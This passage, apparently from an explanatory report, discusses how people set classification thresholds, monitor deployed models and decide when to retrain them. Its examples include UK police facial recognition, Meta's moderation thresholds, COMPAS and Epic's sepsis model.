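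A threshold set by staffing can also change without anyone intending it. If the number of payments doubles before Christmas and the team stays the same size, the 250 highest-scoring payments will have higher scores than before, so the bank will let through payments that it would have stopped in November. The card-fraud system that Carcillo and colleagues studied had a threshold of this kind, with alerts fixed at 100 a day.

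### Is the threshold a value judgement?

To use the formula, the bank has to judge how bad each of the two errors is. It can't learn from payment data how much it should care about a customer who is unable to pay at a till. Even if the bank never states its judgment, any threshold it sets implies how bad one error is relative to the other. For example, a manager who leaves the threshold at 0.5 out of habit has treated both errors as equally bad.

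At Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021, *Fairness On The Ground*) built fairness reviews around two separate questions: how a system should trade one group's interests against another's, and whether it achieves that trade-off in practice. They leave the first to the people who design products and write policies, and answer the second by measurement. To find the trade-off a running system makes, they measure how many cases right at the threshold are truly positive. If 20% of the posts at a removal threshold break the rules, the system removes four acceptable posts there for every bad one, which makes sense only if a missed violation is at least four times as harmful as a mistaken removal.

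A bank can largely measure the costs of missed fraud and false alarms, so choosing a threshold is mostly an ordinary business calculation. The bank knows what it refunds to victims of fraud, it can time its investigators, and it can count the customers who close their accounts after a false alarm. A rough estimate may be enough. In the example, a manager who is sure that a false alarm costs between 5 and 15 doesn't need a more precise figure, because the best threshold is the same across that range.

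Thresholds are harder to agree on when the harms are hard to compare. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in several countries, asked about the right threshold for ADNEX, suggested values from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a clinician accepts 19 false positives for each true positive, and at 40% only 1.5, so their views of the relative harm differed by a factor of almost 13. Better data might explain some of that spread, since hospitals differ in what they can offer. But patients also weigh the outcomes differently, for example because some dread surgery more than others, and those differences are not errors that better measurement could correct.

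Measurement also cannot determine whose losses count. A bank that misses a fraud may lose money, while a customer whose card it wrongly blocks suffers most of the inconvenience. In *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues that every predictive procedure exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision, and that in a fair procedure the thresholds give proper weight to those people's interests.

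Long denies that fairness also requires equal false positive rates between groups. His main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of rearrest. Among defendants in one Florida county whom police did not rearrest, the news organisation ProPublica classed the scores of 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as higher risk. Yet a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Long shows that both facts follow from a difference in overall rearrest rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. When a court applies a single threshold to a calibrated score, the group with the higher rearrest rate has a higher false positive rate. To equalise the false positive rates, the court would have to detain some white defendants and release Black defendants with the same estimated risk.

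### British police and the Police National Database

Long's argument depends on a score meaning the same thing for everyone. Face-matching software measures how similar two photographs are instead of giving a probability, so the cost formula doesn't apply directly. Somebody has to test the software at several thresholds, count both kinds of error at each, and choose a threshold based on the results.

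British police use facial recognition software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, and receives a list of faces whose similarity scores are above the threshold. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. Police treat a match as intelligence, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the faces before anyone acts on it.

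The government commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the database's software, made by Cognitec, on photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched for them among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer for the software to find. It contained none in a further 3,914 searches, so any match in those was false.

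| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all volunteers | False match, Black women | False match, white women | False match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

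At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women probably represents a single false match in about 800 searches for 82 women. The gap is still much too large to be due to chance.

Different base rates can explain the disparity in COMPAS but not this one, because nobody in these searches was in the database. The software scored strangers' faces as more alike in some groups than in others. A score of 0.80 was therefore weaker evidence of identity for a Black woman than for a white man, so a single threshold treated them differently.

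Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test but created another inequality, because the software then found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. A missed match mainly harms the victims of a crime that police fail to solve, whereas a false match, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, harms someone whose photograph is in the database, who could become a suspect.

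The test also probably understates the false match rate in real searches. The laboratory's rule of thumb is that when false matches are rare, they increase in proportion to the number of photographs searched. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so by this rule the false match rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 20%.

#### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

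Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change.

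The higher setting lasted for weeks, though accounts differ slightly on the dates. Wilding and Boffey put the reversal in the month after the increase. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the policing inspectorate later found that the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again before the end of that month.

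The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, said in a statement carried by DESIblitz that the council had not made the reversal lightly and had done so to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council also reissued its training and guidance, and Blakeman said she was confident that these safeguards protected people from the bias.

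Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only to people willing to accept its biases, and called convenience a weak reason to override fundamental rights. Abimbola Johnson, who chairs the independent board scrutinising the police's race action plan, said meetings about the plan had barely discussed facial recognition. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, the elected commissioners and deputy mayor who lead on these subjects, described a concerning in-built bias.

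The fall from 56% to 14% does not show which side was right, because both percentages count searches that returned any match, right or wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred, yet three-quarters of the searches that used to return a possible match now returned none. Blurred CCTV images may score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, in which case officers lost many correct matches. Or many of the lost matches may have been false. To find out, someone would need to check how many of a sample of the lost matches had identified the right person.

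#### What the inspectors found

In 2026, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, the inspection that the government had requested. Its findings are relevant to both parts of the police's argument, that the lower threshold catches more criminals and that human checks prevent harm.

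The inspectors described these searches as valuable when officers use them properly, according to HMICFRS's press release for the inspection, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. However, Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations, and generally could not show that they had improved performance. The forces that asked for the lower threshold had probably noticed a real loss of leads, but they had no good record of how many leads had been useful.

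Some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match was intelligence that needed corroboration before officers acted on it. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. Two had audited that share, ten had audited more, seven had not appointed an auditor, and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none.

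The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to the council's documents, forces had reported none by November 2025, but the records are patchy, so this is only weak reassurance. The database also still held some photographs that police should have deleted, and the people in them could still be falsely matched.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. A better algorithm would make the threshold easier to choose, because police could avoid more false matches without losing as many correct ones. In response to the inspection, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still using the old software at "biased settings". The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office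 says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower on the laboratory's scale.

### Essex Police and a threshold from another product

Essex Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist. If a match is wrong, officers may stop the wrong person. Before using the technology, a police force has a legal duty to consider whether the technology might discriminate.

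In its facial recognition assessment, Essex Police promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" because false positives were equally common in all groups at that level. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* showed that the figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's tests of NEC software, which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces used. Essex, however, used Corsight's software. Each product calculates similarity differently, so the same threshold can be stricter on one than on another.

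By January 2025, five months after its first deployment, Essex Police had neither carried out nor commissioned formal testing. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, called the assessment a cut-and-paste exercise. The force replied that it had recorded one false positive in 1.7 million faces and that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. It did not explain why it had relied on tests of a different product.

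Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings later revised the assessment. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) states that any threshold is specific to the software. He also records that Essex had used a threshold of 55 out of 100 in every deployment, so the force had never used the 0.6 it promised in its earlier assessment.

#### Two tests of the same threshold

Essex Police then had two independent studies of its software, which disagreed. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, University of Cambridge researchers used paid actors and found that the system recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. It recognised men and Black participants more often than others. The force paused its deployments in response.

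The National Physical Laboratory reran video of volunteers walking past cameras on sunny days in 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a recognition rate of 89% at the same threshold, with about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by when the watchlist had 18,000 faces. The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, where false alerts differed significantly between groups.

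The finding for a threshold of 55 is weaker than it sounds. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers triggered a false alert: one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man. Three errors are too few to reveal a difference between groups unless it is extreme. The low number is also reassuring, because a system that rarely raises false alerts can't harm many people through them, even if some groups receive far more of them than others.

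The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised Essex Police not to ignore either study, and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed. The force also asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, about other thresholds. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports his advice that with a threshold above 55, the system might miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7%, which he thought was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

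The 1.7% and the 0.23% cannot be compared directly because they are shares of very different groups. By February 2026 the system had scanned about 2.6 million faces and raised 350 correct alerts. If it recognises between 51% and 89% of the people on the watchlist who walk past, roughly 390 to 690 of them had done so, and 1.7% of that is between 7 and 12 people. If the 0.23% is a share of everyone scanned, it means about 6,000 false alerts. The number would be nearer 600 if Taylor's figure came from the largest test watchlist and Essex used one a tenth of that size. Either way, officers would stop or check many innocent people for each extra person they found.

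No law sets a threshold for such systems. The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance, suggests that false alerts should affect no more than one in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. That would have allowed Essex about 2,600 false alerts, and it recorded four. South Wales Police permits a threshold below 0.64 only with a full written rationale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that a director at the Metropolitan Police has suggested that forces could use lower thresholds in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. The formula supports this in principle, because a miss does more harm in an emergency, but somebody would have to decide when the emergency was over.

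### Meta's thresholds after 7 October 2023

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses models to score posts for how likely they are to break a rule, and its software can remove those above a threshold without human review. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds as an emergency measure for several kinds of content from Israel and Gaza, including hate speech, incitement and graphic violence. It wanted to miss fewer harmful posts in case its human reviewers could not keep up.

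That October, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had also lowered the certainty it required before hiding a hostile comment, from the usual 80% to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If the scores were calibrated, an 80% threshold implies that wrongly hiding one comment is as bad as missing four hostile ones. A 25% threshold implies that missing one is as bad as wrongly hiding three, which changes the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of 12.

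The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the effects of the lower thresholds in December 2023. One case concerned an Instagram video showing injured and dead children after a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored it with a warning screen after the Board took up the case. The Board overturned the original removal and found that the lower thresholds had made Meta more likely to remove acceptable posts about the war. Two months after the attack, Meta had not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels.

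#### The change of direction in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before removing a post. For less serious violations, it would wait for somebody to report the post before acting. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

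Meta's quarterly integrity reports give some of the results, and the magazine WIRED added up the removals.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Removals per quarter, both platforms | Nearly 2.4 billion (late 2024) | Nearly 1.6 billion (early 2025) |
| Mistaken removals in the United States | Number not given | About 50% fewer (early 2025) |
| Precision of removals | 80 to 90% (December 2024) | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram (third quarter of 2025) |
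| Prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook | 0.06 to 0.07% | 0.07 to 0.08% (early 2025) |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | 0.06 to 0.07% | About 0.09% (early 2025) |

Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking the rules, by having people label a sample. There were fewer removals, fewer mistakes and slightly more harmful content on view, as one would expect from higher thresholds.

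The halving of mistakes does not by itself show better judgement, because a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if its judgement stays the same. Precision is the more useful figure, and by Kaplan's rough estimate it improved only modestly, if at all. The rise in prevalence is larger than it looks, because an increase of 0.01 percentage points means another 100,000 views of bullying or harassment for every billion views.

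These figures cannot isolate the effect of the thresholds. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, and a post that the new rules allow no longer counts towards prevalence, even if it hurts people. Platform-wide averages also hide what happened in particular languages or to particular groups. The lower thresholds of 2023 applied to posts from one region, and a large increase in mistakes there would barely change a worldwide figure.

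The figures also don't measure how much harm either kind of error does. A wrongly removed video counts as one mistake whether it is evidence of a war crime or a clip of no importance. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. It called on the company to assess how the changes might affect human rights, including in countries in crisis, and to report on its progress every six months.

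## Monitoring: finding out whether a deployed model still works

People set a threshold using tests of the model at one point in time. Customers, criminals, patients and equipment then change, and the model can get worse without any visible fault. Monitoring means measuring a deployed system to check whether it still works as intended. Software can do most of the measuring, but people have to decide what to measure, how long to wait for reliable results and how bad those results must be before somebody acts.

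### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the cases a model receives. In December, the example bank's customers make more large purchases, often at shops they have never used before. The mix of payments has changed, but a payment with any given features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was in November.

Concept drift is a change in how often a given answer is correct for the same kind of case. Suppose small purchases at petrol stations were almost always genuine until a gang started using them to test stolen cards. These payments look the same as before, but more of them are now fraudulent, and a model trained on last year's data will keep giving them low fraud scores.

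Data drift changes P(X), how often cases with features X occur. Concept drift changes P(Y | X), the probability that Y is the correct answer for a case with those features. A calibrated fraud score estimates P(Y | X), so only concept drift necessarily changes the right score. Data drift can still do harm if the model was trained on too few examples of the newly common cases.

It is hard to tell from a model's inputs alone whether a change in the data has made its predictions wrong. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web shop whose model uses customers' ages and recent page visits to predict who will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, the average age of its customers falls, but the model's predictions remain sound. If a competitor advertises to young people instead, the shop's young customers change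 their browsing habits and begin to leave, so the model is now wrong about them. Software that monitors only the inputs will report drift in both cases.

### What a team can watch

| Signal | Example at the bank | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average amount, share of payments abroad | At once | Concept drift that barely changes the inputs |
| Scores | Share of payments above the threshold | At once | Frauds that score as low as genuine payments |
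| Outcomes | Precision and recall, from confirmed labels | After days or months | Recent changes, and cases nobody checked |
| Complaints | Disputes, calls about blocked cards | After minutes or months | Harm that people don't notice or report |

Checking inputs is the best way to find broken data. If a shop's terminal starts sending amounts in pence instead of pounds, its average payment jumps a hundredfold the same day. Scores quickly summarise everything the model receives, but a change in them is ambiguous. If the share of flagged payments doubles, either fraud has doubled or the model has gone wrong. The petrol-station fraud might not show up in either signal, because a few dozen extra small purchases are hard to notice among thousands of genuine ones.

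Outcomes are the only direct evidence of whether the model's answers are right. Complaints are easier to collect, but they reveal some kinds of error more than others. A customer whose card is declined phones immediately, while one who has lost a small sum may never notice. A patient whose illness a model missed probably doesn't know that a model was used. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study of AI in radiology, describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive. Hospitals rely on informal feedback from users, audits after the fact and reports of harm, so they can be slow to find a problem.

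### Outcomes that arrive late

In an example by Leest and colleagues, a web shop cannot label a customer as lost until a set period has passed, perhaps a month or a year. The example bank learns of missed frauds through disputes, much later than it confirms flagged ones.

This makes the model look better than it is. Suppose the bank flags 90 of each day's 100 frauds, and customers have disputed half of the missed ones after a month. The bank then knows of 95 frauds and calculates a recall of 90 ÷ 95, or 95%, when the true figure is 90%. If the model later catches only 70, the bank will know of 85 after a month and calculate 82%. The overestimate has grown from 5 percentage points to 12, so the early figure is most misleading when the model is doing badly.

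A manager can wait three months for a more accurate figure, but by then it will be three months out of date. Or the manager can correct the early figure using past patterns of disputes, which assumes that customers still complain at the same rate. The right choice depends on how quickly the bank would lose money if the model failed.

### Cases that nobody checks

An organisation learns some outcomes only if it looks for them. In the threshold example, the bank flagged its top two score bands, which left 9,600 payments a day unflagged, 10 of them fraudulent. If investigators audit a random 1,000 of these unflagged payments, they will find about one fraud on average (1,000 × 10 ÷ 9,600).

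One fraud is very little to base an estimate on. The bank knows it caught 90 frauds that day, and it estimates the number it missed by multiplying the audit's result by 9.6.

| Frauds found in the audit | How often this happens | Estimated missed frauds | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | About 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | About 19 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 29 or more | 76% or less |

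A third of such audits would find no missed frauds, making the model look perfect. If the number of missed frauds doubled to 20 a day, an audit of 1,000 would still find one or none 37% of the time, and the manager would see no cause for concern.

The bank in the earlier example can check 250 cases a day, so an audit of 1,000 would occupy its whole team for four days. To estimate the number of missed frauds to within about 20%, the team would have to find around 100 of them, which would take about 96,000 checks, or more than a year of its time. Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily from payments just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for it. This helps if missed frauds cluster there, but it reveals little about new kinds of fraud with very low scores.

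Any formula for the size of the audit requires a judgement about what a late discovery would cost. If each missed fraud costs the bank 200, an unnoticed rise from 10 to 20 a day would cost it an extra 60,000 over 30 days. Customers would report much of that fraud anyway, which makes a small audit easier to defend. Other organisations can rely less on such reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper on whether British hospitals could let software clear X-rays without a radiologist, proposes that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared images. It argues that reports of harm are not enough on their own because people rarely file them for medical devices.

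### Alarm limits and alert fatigue

A team can't study every chart every day, so it sets limits and has software raise an alarm when a measurement crosses one. A common check for inputs is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a feature in two periods and finds the value where the share of cases below it differs most. If 60% of payments used to be below 50 and 70% are now, the gap there is 10 percentage points. With 10,000 payments in each period, a gap of about two points is statistically significant, though it may make no practical difference.

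An alarm limit is another threshold, with its own false positives and false negatives. A bank that tests 32 features a day, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, can expect 1.6 false alarms a day by chance when nothing has changed. Reducing the risk to 1% lowers that to about one every three days, but the bank will also take longer to notice a real change.

People who receive many pointless alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Engineers complained of it when Shankar and colleagues interviewed them about their on-call work. Leest and colleagues argue that fixing this requires knowledge that the person on call often lacks, since that person may be looking after models that other teams built for unfamiliar parts of the business. The right response also depends on the cause of the alarm. A seasonal change that comes back every year may call for an earlier version of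 the model, a brief disturbance for a simpler model until it passes, and a sudden lasting change for retraining.

#### Recording what experts expect

Leest and colleagues propose a method, Expert Monitoring, for collecting this knowledge in advance. Engineers interview people in marketing, product development and other departments about events that could make the model wrong, and review past drops in performance for more examples. They record each event as a scenario, with a description, its likely severity and duration, and optionally what to do about it. The interviewees also estimate how each event would change the model's inputs and say how sure they are. For a campaign aimed at teenagers, for instance, they might expect an average customer age of 18, give or take a year.

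When the software detects a change in the inputs, it compares the recent data with each scenario:

Bayes factor = probability of the recent data under the scenario ÷ probability of the same data if nothing has changed

A Bayes factor of 20 means the data are 20 times as probable under the scenario as under ordinary conditions. Experts can also rate a scenario as more or less common, which raises or lowers its ranking. The engineer on call sees the ranked list, or the software carries out the recorded response once the factor passes a set limit.

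The evidence so far comes from simulations. The method identified scenarios most accurately when the experts' estimates were confident and close to the truth, but it could still succeed with a poor estimate if the expert had said they were unsure. Leest and colleagues had not yet tested whether real experts can supply such estimates or whether engineers find the results useful. The method can recognise only events that somebody thought of beforehand, and it starts only when the inputs change noticeably, so it would probably miss the petrol-station fraud.

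### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems makes the electronic records software used in more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

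Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

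At the threshold examined in the study, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67%, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

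Much of the gap between the two sets of results came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition of sepsis was of little clinical use, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

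A later study supports this explanation. When researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the model was no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who orders a blood test probably suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order mostly reflects the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was also less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

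The model's poor performance need not have come from drift, because it may have been just as weak on the first day. A hospital that only watched for changes after installation could have seen steady charts for years. To detect the weakness, the hospital had to test the model on its own patients.

#### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, they found the threshold for each at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

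| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which ran unseen in the background and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version also kept most of its accuracy (AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90) on scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's, and staff still face more than 20 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours.

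Unflagged cases are a problem here too, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis both the model and the doctors missed therefore counts as healthy. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the prediction more likely to be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. On Epic's advice, the researchers also disregarded scores from the first hour, before a blood count was available. This excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, that began in that hour.

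Two other evaluations ran the new version silently, so its alerts could not influence care. They show how much the conclusion depends on the evaluator's choices.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first used the usual method of giving each patient a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then judged the model's predictions hour by hour, as a clinician would see them. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

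Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for alert fatigue. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that mattered. This conflicts with the advice of Wong and colleagues (2026), who recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. They found that it did so substantially but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues used a version of the model that the hospitals had not adjusted to their own patients, so muting might lower the AUC of an adjusted version less. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting switched on.

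In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. One definition identified 5,832 cases and another 2,366. The same model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. The researchers also recalculated accuracy every week to look for drift and found none, but the study lasted less than six months.

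These studies are good evidence that the second version ranks patients better than the first, but they don't show that it saves lives. Two of them kept the scores hidden from clinicians, and the four-system study was not designed to measure effects on patients. Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

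### How many organisations check their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals that rely on a supplier's model may have the most need to test it, because the supplier developed it on patients elsewhere, but they often lack the staff.

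*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the US health department, reports that the 2024 survey showed improvement.

| Activity | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Testing for bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
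| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey, partly because it includes hospitals whose models were not connected to the patient record. Of the hospitals it analyzed, 53% monitored most or all of their models after launch, and 33% did none of the three activities consistently.

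Both sets of figures may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and although the researchers adjusted for size, location and similar characteristics, hospitals with good records may still have been more willing to answer. One person answered for each hospital, usually someone senior in information technology, and 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch. The quality of the monitoring is also unclear, because a "yes" could mean a weekly comparison with patients' outcomes or a single review a month after installation.

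There is less evidence from other industries, and it is older. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, conducted between January and April 2022. Of the 160 who answered a question about what percentage of deployed projects have their models monitored, a third said below 20%, another 21% said between 20% and 40%, and only 19% said 80% or more. When asked what their own projects monitored, 63% chose inputs and outputs, and 13% chose fairness.

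The researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, and many respondents worked in Brazil, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole. Respondents also estimated from memory. Still, a majority could be wrong that monitoring is the exception only if they had overlooked a great deal of it. Respondents' main difficulties with monitoring were choosing what to measure and having to build their own tools.

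## Retraining: deciding when to update a model and whether to release it

When monitoring suggests that a model has got worse, the usual remedy is to retrain it. Software can do the fitting by itself, but people decide when to start, which data to use, what test the new version must pass and which users get it first.

### How often to retrain

The engineers in the Berkeley interviews retrained their models anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific way of choosing how often to retrain. A simple calculation gives a starting point.

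Suppose each update costs R. A new model costs nothing extra on its first day, but as it becomes stale its additional errors cost g more each day. If the bank retrains every T days, the daily cost of staleness climbs steadily from 0 to g × T, so it averages half of that. Spreading the cost of the update over the same T days adds R ÷ T a day:

average daily cost = R ÷ T + (g × T) ÷ 2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

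T = √(2R ÷ g)

Ford Harris derived the same formula in 1913 to work out how much stock a business should order at a time. If an update costs the example bank 5,000 and staleness raises the bank's daily costs by 10 each day, the best interval between updates is √1,000, or about 32 days.

| Interval | Daily cost of updating | Average daily cost of staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 625 | 40 | 665 |
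| 16 days | 313 | 80 | 393 |
| 32 days | 156 | 160 | **316** |
| 64 days | 78 | 320 | 398 |
| 128 days | 39 | 640 | 679 |

Retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the total by only about a quarter. Because the best interval depends on the square root of g, a manager would have to misjudge g by a factor of four to choose an interval that far off.

That tolerance is useful, because both inputs are human estimates. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) includes experts' time, data cleaning and the risk of deploying a new model in the cost of retraining, along with computing. The cost of that risk in particular has to be estimated, because nobody sends a bill for it. The daily increase g depends on how fast the model gets worse and how much its errors cost. At the bank, where a missed fraud costs 200, a g of 10 means that after 20 days the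 model misses one more fraud a day than it did at the start. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged payments is too small to reveal such a slow decline. The bank could instead test several old versions of the model on recent labelled payments and see how much worse the older ones do.

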